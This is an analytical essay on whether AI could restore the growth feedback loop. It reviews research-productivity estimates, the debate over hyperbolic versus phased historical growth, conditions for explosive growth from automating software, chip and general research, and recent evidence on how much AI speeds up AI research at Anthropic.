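Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing a field's growth rate by its effective number of researchers, which they estimated as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. For the US economy, the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years on average.

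Bloom and his colleagues also studied single products and industries, because a total for the whole economy could mislead. The extra researchers might have spread out over more products without becoming less productive at improving each one. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace from the early 1970s to 2014, but they needed 18 times as many researchers by the end. Research productivity also fell in farming and medicine, and in most of the firms they examined.

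Returns to research vary widely. Research effort on chips grew by about 7 percent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 percent, so 1 percent more effort went with about 5 percent more transistors, a return of about 5. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues' estimates imply a return of only about 0.3. Even with the higher return, progress in chips did not accelerate, because research effort came mostly from hiring, and more transistors did not automatically bring more researchers.

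Roodman doubts that population growth, which Jones uses to explain the steady pace, is a full explanation. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income growth hardly changed. A partial answer is that research can grow faster than population while the share of people working in it rises. But that share cannot rise forever, so if this explanation is right, the steady growth is temporary.

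Davidson expects income growth to slow if population growth does, and considers stagnation highly plausible this century. In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he gives explanations like Jones's a probability of about 75 percent. In one rival theory, growth holds steady because new firms keep appearing and spread research over ever more products. Davidson objects that this would require the number of firms to grow faster than the population, although many markets have become more concentrated.

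### A smooth curve or separate steps

The growth rate of the world economy has clearly risen over the past ten thousand years, but researchers disagree about whether it rose continuously. Roodman fitted a hyperbola with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his model, an epidemic or a run of bad harvests affects all later growth, because the next advance starts from a lower level. His best estimate of the growth exponent is 1.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the model's predicted range.

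Projected forwards from 2019, output in the model almost certainly becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman reads this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could expand enormously or collapse, rather than as a literal forecast. The projection also fits recent growth poorly. Without the shocks, a curve with this exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output grew by about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period.

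Hanson (2000) instead described the record of world output as a sequence of exponential phases. Output doubled about every 220,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 900 years under farming. Once the industrial phase is fully under way, its output doubles in a little over six years, a rate the world economy has never sustained for long. Each phase begins as a tiny part of the economy and eventually outgrows the one before. Total growth can therefore accelerate even if each part grows at a constant rate and the size of the economy has no effect on how fast it grows.

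If growth sped up again by a ratio similar to those between Hanson's three phases, output would double in days or weeks. But there are only two such ratios, which is very little to extrapolate from.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel argued that the early figures are too poor to support a smooth hyperbola. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The archaeological data he considered most reliable were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. When he fitted population figures up to 1700, the growth exponent was between 0.8 and 1.5, a range that includes ordinary exponential growth. He thought a single change around the Industrial Revolution explained the evidence at least as well as a smooth hyperbola.

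The acceleration before 1600 depends on the population estimate for the year 1. In Kremer's data, growth roughly doubles, from 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.073 percent between then and 1600. These rates assume a population of 170 million in the year 1, but his appendix also lists John Durand's estimate of 300 million. With Durand's estimate, growth falls slightly, from 0.043 percent in the earlier period to 0.037 percent in the later one.

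Using several data sets helps less than it might, because they share sources. Kremer took most of his figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. The economic historian Angus Maddison also relied heavily on that atlas for the period before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*. DeLong took his population figures from Kremer and, in one of his two methods, estimated early incomes from population growth. Hanson then used DeLong's estimates of output. A model that links population to output may fit such a series partly because the early output figures were themselves estimated from population.

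Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that McEvedy and Jones thought of history as bursts of growth followed by plateaus, so any bias in their numbers should count against his smooth curve. Random errors should also weaken the relationship he found. An estimate that is too low for one date makes growth up to the next date look too fast, so low population seems to go with high growth.

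Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted in a reply to Garfinkel that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He thought removing them made little difference to the choice between the two accounts, because growth also accelerated over longer periods and after 1500, when the data are better. He added that a model with three separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that growth after 1500 would look much the same if one transition had taken a few centuries. The spread of American crops such as potatoes and maize to the Old World also boosted population in a way that might never be repeated.

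Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for history as a whole, but the evidence for smooth acceleration between the start of farming and 1500 is very weak. The better-documented rise in growth after 1500 is compatible with either a feedback loop or a single transition.

### Whether machines could restore the loop

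Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output further. Since the earlier loop produced super-exponential growth, he thinks we should expect the new one to do the same by default.

For this to work, machines have to take over people's role in producing both goods and ideas. The same person could farm and invent, and each new generation could do every kind of work. Machines that only build things would add to output without adding ideas, and machines that only do research would still depend on people to apply their results. Some of the extra output also has to go into building more machines.

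If machines meet these conditions, Kremer's threshold also applies to them. Growth accelerates if the return to research, λ/β, is larger than the exponent on inputs that cannot be expanded, such as land. A return of 0.3 is enough if those inputs have an exponent of 0.1, but not if people remain necessary and raise the exponent to 0.5.

Kremer points out that the population record gives only a combination of λ and β, so it can't settle what the return is. To separate them, he assumed that technology grows by 2 percent a year when population grows by 1 percent, which implies a return of 2. Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply a return of about 0.3, largely because they count research effort, which has grown much faster than population. If land's exponent is one-third, the old population loop accelerates strongly with a return of 2 but falls just short of accelerating with a return of 0.3.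 This supports Garfinkel's warning that the model may no longer be hyperbolic when it uses recent data.

The record is an even poorer guide to how fast growth could be, because no past economy could manufacture its workers. People take about two decades to grow up, and world population has never grown much faster than 2 percent a year. Factories might produce machines far more quickly, or shortages of energy and materials might slow production.

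If Garfinkel is right that growth changed only once, there may never have been a strong feedback loop to restore. Davidson's case would then lose its historical precedent, but it also rests on models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the past century. Many of these models predict explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30 percent a year, once machines can replace workers well enough. He concludes that such growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

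## Automated research: how loops through software, chips and output combine

AI systems that replaced people in research would start several feedback loops at once. They could write better AI software, which would let the same chips do more research. They could design better chips, which would run more AI systems. They could also raise output across the economy, and some of it would pay for more chips. Jones's research equation with AI labour and fixed compute includes only the software loop. The other loops matter because together they may all accelerate growth, even if each is too weak to do so alone.

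Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the condition under which this happens. They use "explosive" for any super-exponential growth, however slow, whereas Davidson's 2021 report used it only for growth above 30 percent a year.

Their model contains two kinds of loop. A technological loop runs between fields of research. Better software helps design chips, for instance, and better chips help write software. An economic loop runs through spending. More output buys more machines and research, which raise output again.

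### How two fading loops can accelerate together

Suppose software and chips each get harder to improve as they advance, but progress in either speeds up research on the other. Let S be the efficiency of software and H the computing power that a dollar buys. The growth rate of S is proportional to Hᵘ/Sᵇ, and the growth rate of H is proportional to Sᵛ/Hᵈ. The exponents u and v measure the spillovers between the fields, while b and d measure the diminishing returns within each field, after counting any help the field gives itself. Both b and d are above zero, so progress in either technology would slow down if the other stood still.

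If software improves by 1 percent, chip research speeds up, and chips eventually become v/d percent better than they would have been. Each 1 percent gain in chips in turn makes software u/b percent better. One round trip therefore turns a 1 percent gain in software into a gain of (v/d) × (u/b) percent. Growth accelerates if that is more than 1 percent, which means that the product of the spillovers has to exceed the product of the diminishing returns:

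u × v > b × d.

If b and d are both 0.5 and both spillovers are 0.6, a 1 percent gain in software leads to a further gain of 1.44 percent after one round of the loop and 2.07 percent after two. With spillovers of 0.4, the gain after one round is only 0.64 percent, and it keeps shrinking. A strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, so spillovers of 1.5 and 0.2 also pass the test. But if software helps chip research and chips don't help software research, the product of the spillovers is zero and there is no loop between them.

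### The explosion condition

The full model has four sectors in which AI can take over tasks from people: the production of goods and services, software research, chip research, and general research, which raises productivity in the rest of the economy. The amount of AI labour depends on the efficiency of the software, the computing power a dollar buys, and the money spent on chips, which rises with output. Growth is explosive if

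fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| fY | Share of people's tasks in production that AI has taken over | 0 to 1 |
| fS, fH, fA | The same share in software, chip and general research | 0 to 1 |
| βS | How quickly software gets harder to improve | 1 |
| βH | How quickly chips get harder to improve | 0.2 |
| βA | How quickly general productivity gets harder to improve | 3.1 |
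| 1 − α | Labour's share of income | about 0.6 |

Each β here is relative to the effect of research effort, so the return to research, λ/β in Jones's equation, is 1/β. The returns are 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research. The last two are close to the figures that Bloom and his colleagues' study of research productivity implies for chips and the whole economy.

The sum is easiest to understand by following a 1 percent increase in AI labour through the economy. AI does only a share fS of software research, so research effort rises by fS percent and software eventually improves by fS/βS percent. By the same reasoning, chips improve by fH/βH percent and general productivity rises by fA/βA percent. Output rises by more than productivity because a more productive economy also builds more machinery. Dividing fA/βA by labour's share of income, 1 − α, accounts for this. AI labour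 in production raises output by a further fY percent once the economy has built the machinery to go with it.

All four gains increase AI labour again. Better software and chips increase it directly, and higher output increases it by paying for more chips. A 1 percent increase in AI labour therefore leads to a further percentage increase equal to the sum, and growth accelerates if the sum is above 1. The sum works like Burtsev's reproduction number.

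For software and chips alone, the condition is equivalent to the product rule. If AI does half of software research, the software loop has a strength of 0.5. If it does 15 percent of chip research, the chip loop has a strength of 0.15/0.2, or 0.75. Each loop would fade alone, but their strengths add up to 1.25, which is above the threshold of 1. In the product rule, the spillovers are 0.5 and 0.15, which multiply to 0.075. The remaining diminishing returns are 0.5 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.025, so the product of the spillovers is larger.

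### How much automation the model needs

If AI takes over the same share f of tasks in all four sectors, the sum is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54), or 7.54f. It passes 1 when f reaches about 13 percent. This threshold rounds to the same figure for any labour share between 50 and 70 percent.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 7.54f | 13% |
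| Software and chip research | 6f | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | Full automation only reaches the threshold |
| General research only | 0.54f | Out of reach |

Chip research dominates because its return is so high. A task there counts five times as much as a task in software research or production, and about nine times as much as one in general research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives a ratio of about ten between chip research and the production of final goods, which is closer to the nine for general research than to the five for production.

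According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8 percent of tasks, well below the threshold, would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and another five percentage points would make growth explosive. Each extra point raises growth by more than the last because the loops amplify one another's gains. With 5 percent of tasks automated everywhere, an initial 1 percent gain in AI labour grows to 1.6 percent once it has passed through all the loops, and with 12 percent automated, it grows to about 10 percent.

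### Full automation of software research

AI companies are trying to automate software research first, so uneven automation is a more natural case than an even spread. Suppose AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in the other three sectors. Software then contributes 1 to the sum, chips 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, this leads to a singularity within six years.

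In this case, with βS at 1, software would grow only exponentially on a fixed stock of chips. Its growth accelerates because the stock of chips also grows and AI helps to improve the chips. Three-quarters of the excess over 1 comes from the 5 percent of chip research that AI has taken over.

The sum determines whether growth accelerates, but the date of the singularity also depends on how fast the technologies are growing at the start. The simulation starts from the rapid recent trends in AI. The column cites estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. An economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach its singularity, so the 13 percent and the six years come from different scenarios.

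Ord's argument about generation times also applies here, so six years is only an upper limit on how long the equations can describe the economy. Davidson and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and back-of-the-envelope.

### What the results depend on

The thresholds depend most on the hardware estimate. Trammell and Korinek point out in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) that Bloom and his colleagues' figures give a return of about 5 only if chipmakers gained nothing from progress in other industries. If better lasers or chemicals from those industries helped, the estimate counts other people's work as that of chip researchers. If the return is lower and the other values stay the same, the thresholds change as follows.

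| Return to chip research | All four sectors | Software and chip research | Chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | Not passed even at 100% |

There is less evidence for the software value. It rests partly on chess engines, for which researchers have decades of data on both effort and efficiency. But chess engines are narrow software, and developers can test an improvement with little computing power by letting two versions play each other, while testing a new way to train a large AI model can take a great deal. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists a return of 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems.

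With a software return of 0.8, the six-year scenario has a sum of 1.13 and growth still accelerates. Lowering the chip return to 1 as well reduces the sum to 0.93, and growth no longer accelerates, even though AI does all the software research. So the finding holds if either estimate is moderately too high, but not if both are.

Another assumption is that returns stay constant however far the technologies advance. The transistor data behind the chip estimate cover about four decades, in which chips improved a few million times. That is a long record for economics, but a singularity requires the same return at every level beyond it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, compare research to fishing. AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, but it does not change how many fish are in the pond. If good ideas run out, β rises and the sum falls.

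The base model also has no bottlenecks. It combines tasks in a Cobb-Douglas form, which means that 1 percent more AI labour always adds the same percentage to output, however scarce human labour becomes by comparison. Output could therefore grow without limit even if a fixed number of people still did 87 percent of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues believe bottlenecks are important in reality, and they show separately that AI could offset them by taking over new tasks fast enough.

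I would be wrong to treat the 13 percent as a forecast or a measured tipping point.

 The number follows from a few uncertain returns and a convenient formula, and its main use is to show which sectors matter most.

### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek separate two changes that the sum adds together: machines replacing people in production and machines replacing them in research. Automating production is the surer route to fast growth. If machines can do all the work of making things, including more machines, output no longer depends on the number of workers. Suppose a machine can produce half its own value each year and the economy reinvests a fifth of its output. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines grows by 10 percent a year, even with no improvement in technology.

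If the machines also get better, the growth rate itself rises. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, and they call a singularity Type II. In this example, when technology improves at a constant 2 percent a year, the contribution of machines to growth takes 35 years to rise from 10 percent to 20 percent. Full automation of production can therefore bring very fast growth that accelerates quite slowly.

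Even with limited natural resources, growth could be much faster than it is today. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. If that share stays at 5 percent and the supply of resources is fixed, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times today. Technology that improved by 1 percent a year would then support growth of 20 percent a year, though the growth rate would no longer rise.

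Automating research alone has a less certain effect. If production still requires people, growth accelerates only if the return to research is above 1. Bloom and his colleagues estimate that the return is about a third for the whole economy. With that return and a population growing at 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

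Research effort could still grow enormously before a shortage of people to build chips slowed it down. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. This burst of research might last long enough for AI to work out how to automate production too.

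The return might be higher for AI than for people. Part of the measured decline in research productivity may have come from hiring less able researchers as the profession grew, a problem that copying the best AI system would avoid. One estimate that corrects for this gives a return of three-fifths, still below 1. But research may need information that only economic activity produces, such as what workers learn on the job. Companies may also invest less in research if each invention loses its value to the next one almost immediately.

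When machines do part of the work in both production and research, Trammell and Korinek find that growth is hyperbolic if

ξ/(1 − α) > β.

Here ξ is the exponent on capital in research, and α is capital's exponent in production, including the tasks that AI has taken over. This is the explosion condition without its software and chip terms. With a β of 3.1 and fully automated research, growth becomes hyperbolic once capital's share of income exceeds 68 percent. If labour's share is now 60 percent, AI would have to take over about 46 percent of people's tasks in production for capital to reach that threshold.

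Aghion and colleagues had already found that a singularity does not require full automation. In their model, if machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, a β below 1 is enough to produce one. Jones has since marked a mistaken step in the published proof and credits Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands. But it depends on the same Cobb-Douglas form as the 13 percent figure. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, a singularity requires machines to do all of them.

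The 2026 model's thresholds for explosive growth are low because it treats software and chips as separate sectors with high returns, and this result depends mostly on its assumptions about chips. Without those two sectors, AI would have to take over 65 percent of tasks in production and general research to make growth explosive, instead of 13 percent.

Economists who leave research out of their models tend to expect much less growth from AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts forecasts of growth above 30 percent a year with that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years. Trammell and Korinek cite Acemoglu's work as an example of analysis that focuses on production.

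### The odds for software, chip design and chip factories

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, put rough probabilities on three loops. In the software loop, AI improves AI software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also build the factories and make the chips. Each probability is conditional on AI already doing all the work in the loop.

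| Loop | Estimated return | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1, possibly higher | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The estimate for chip technology starts from a return of 5, which counts all inputs to chip research. If human thinking makes up 60 percent of those inputs, the return to thinking alone is about 3. Better chips can also run more capable models, which might double the figure to 6. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill then cut it to about 4 because good ideas become scarcer. They also allow for a further reduction because some experts believe current chip designs are close to fundamental limits.

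The argument for chip production relies less on estimates. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives a return of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity. This probably explains why this loop has the best odds even though its return may be only slightly above 1.

When loops combine, their returns add up, as in the explosion condition, so the combined odds of acceleration are higher than the separate ones. They are still lower than they would be if the loops were independent. In that case, the chance that at least one of software and chip technology accelerates on its own would be about 83 percent, already more than the 75 percent in the table. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain that the loops share some weaknesses. For example, if greater intelligence contributes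 little to research, all three loops are weaker. This makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than they would be if the loops were independent.

These are judgements from a note labelled as rough research, and they leave out regulation and other human constraints, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. Speed also matters. A chip factory takes years to build, so the loop with the best odds of accelerating may also have the longest generation time.

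## How strong the feedback loop in AI research is now

AI systems already write much of the code at the companies that develop them, so the software loop is running, though people are still part of it. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used public data to estimate roughly whether the loop could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They concluded that it is probably still too weak for that but is getting stronger.

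### The test and its result

A gain in AI capability takes three steps to come back as a further gain. More capable models add to research effort. The extra effort makes algorithms more efficient, so a model of a given capability takes less computing power to train. Developers can then train a more capable model with the computing power they already have. Each step has an elasticity, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product of the elasticities is above 1:

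return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

When growth is steady, the return to research, λ/β, equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency tripled each year. Research staff and the computing power used for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

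They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Across past models, each doubling of training compute came with a gain of about 4.5 points. If doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute, the response of capability is 6.5 in the units of the test.

With values of 1 and 6.5, the remaining term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must make research about 15 percent more productive. This is because adding a point requires algorithms to become roughly 15 percent more efficient, which takes 15 percent more research effort when the return is 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would pass the test if switching from the older model to the newer one raised its research productivity by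 15 percent.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In a survey about a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that they were four times as productive with AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Passing the test would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same range.

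A loop that fails the test can still speed up research considerably. Multiplying 1, 0.087 (the exact value behind the 9 percent) and 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency then leads to a further gain of 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent and so on, bringing the total gain to about 2.3 percent. AI could therefore double the pace of progress, but progress would still depend on growing budgets.

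### How uncertain the inputs are

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ enough to change the result. The threefold yearly gain covers only pretraining, the initial training of a model on a large body of data, while other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list cover the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, the threshold under each estimate is as follows.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
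|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (whole process) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (whole process) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which estimate is right.

Research effort is also hard to measure because companies don't publish how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and inference (running finished models). OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If this made total research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower than 1 unless algorithmic progress also sped up. Cunningham and colleagues left inference out because it is probably still a small part of research spending.

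The fourfold speed-up is probably too high. According to gentic.news, it was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and gave it little weight because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR had already found that people struggle to judge such gains accurately. In its broader survey of technical workers, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point.

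Even a correct figure for engineers would overstate the gain to research, because research also needs experiments. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has the same weight in research, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the response of research effort, which doesn't rely on surveys. By their figures, an extra ECI point adds as much to AI research labour as 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. This gain is weighted by inference's share of research spending. At 30 percent, the loop would pass the test only if inference took up at least about half of research spending. At 15 percent, it would fail even if inference took up the whole budget.

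There are good reasons to think the loop is strengthening. The 9 percent is an average over a period that began with almost no measurable benefit, so the latest gains may be larger. For example, if productivity rose by only 20 percent over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 15 percent per point. Anthropic also tested how often its models chose a better next step in AI research than human researchers did. Models released in 2025 did so 50 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent in April 2026.

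### What could hold the loop back

The elasticities could also fall as AI does more of the research, because extra AI labour helps less if each new idea still takes a lot of compute to test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10 percent into final training runs. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but the company had no more compute to test them with, progress would speed up only as far as AI also chose better ideas or designed tests that needed less compute.

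In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers' work can replace experimental compute, using changes in the relative price of the two. The September 2026 paper, which both worked on with Cunningham, calls their findings inconclusive. An experiment that randomly gave teams different amounts of labour and compute would provide better evidence but be expensive.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possible effect with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold,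 but further improvement adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

This pattern may only reflect what developers were looking for. Because their budgets kept growing, they had little reason to search for methods that work best in small runs. An AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips might find such methods, so Gundlach's result doesn't rule out fast progress without more compute.

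Data could be another limit. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress has come from better data. Filtering out poor text may help only once, but companies can keep building new training tasks, and AI can help them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why this is easiest in mathematics and coding. A model can generate many problems and keep those whose answers pass a check as training data for its successor. This method works less well where answers are hard to check. A 2024 study, by contrast, suggests that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data, in which case data may not become a bottleneck.

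AI research agents may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues at METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that outside contributors compete to train faster. Human labour cost roughly 2,500 dollars for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. These results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about where the limit lies, but they show why early success can be a poor guide to later gains.

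### Growth spurts

A loop can also fade because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two necessary stages and the total computing cost is the sum of their costs. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two stages, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Let each stage account for half the cost at first, and let AI improve only the second.

| Improvement in the second stage | Overall efficiency (start = 1) | Second stage's share of cost |
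|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2× | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10× | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100× | 1.98 | 1% |

However much AI improves the second stage, overall efficiency can never double, because the first stage still costs as much as it did before.

The last column also shows how much overall efficiency rises when the second stage improves by 1 percent. The gain is 0.5 percent at the start and 0.09 percent after a tenfold improvement. The loop weakens in the same proportion, so a loop that starts with a strength of 1.5, well above the threshold, falls to 1 once the second stage is twice as efficient and to 0.27 once it is ten times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. The acceleration can resume if AI learns to improve the other stage.

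A spurt also ends sooner when there is little room for improvement. If a program uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, improving the program can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may improve much more, so the length of a spurt depends on which algorithms AI is good at improving.

In computer engineering, Amdahl's law describes how the stages of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the constraint.

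### Narrow and broad capability

The discussion so far has treated capability as a single quantity, but the skills that improve algorithms may differ from those useful in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which feeds back into AI research, from broad capability, which raises economic output. The feedback loop depends only on narrow capability, so AI could rapidly get better at making algorithms more efficient while improving slowly at running a business or caring for patients.

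Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, including AI research itself and much of mathematics and software. Progress could still spread if, for example, a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any task.

Benchmarks mostly consist of well-defined tasks, so a sharp rise in scores could reflect faster progress on such tasks without much change in broad capability.

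### What the capability trends show

Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Its later data, up to September 2026, show about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace has been steady since the speed-up. AI's help with research is unlikely to have caused the speed-up, which came before Anthropic released Claude Code and at about the time developers began training models to reason step by step.

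Most of the growth in scores can be explained without any feedback from AI to research. With a response of 6.5, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which adds another 9 or 10 points. The total is slightly more than Epoch measured, and over half of it comes from larger training runs. Steady growth in compute can't explain an acceleration, though, which would require compute to grow faster than before or something else to change.

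METR's time horizons also suggest faster progress. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with the seven months METR reported in 2025. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated doubling times of about four months.

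METR's tests can no longer measure the best models well, so it is hard to say whether the horizons are still accelerating. The January update increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but that is still few for measuring models that can do a day's work or more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR gave Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. The horizon for an 80 percent success rate, a better guide to work that people can delegate without checking, is always much shorter.

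### Faster progress inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining scores for unreleased models. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, they found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

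The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Including models from developers other than Anthropic reduces it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the estimate for Anthropic alone could be the better guide.

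Unreleased models account for part of the difference between METR's result and the steady public trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule out a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, a reading that the public models alone would allow. He also reports that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its published report on the model's capabilities and risks.

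Even if progress has doubled in speed, the feedback loop may not be the only cause. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that most of AI's contribution comes from people using it as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

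Even if training compute isn't growing faster, companies could still be spending more on AI labour. Running thousands of AI agents takes chips, and growing revenue lets companies pay for more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. An acceleration that depends on this revenue is real, but it wouldn't pass a test that holds compute fixed.

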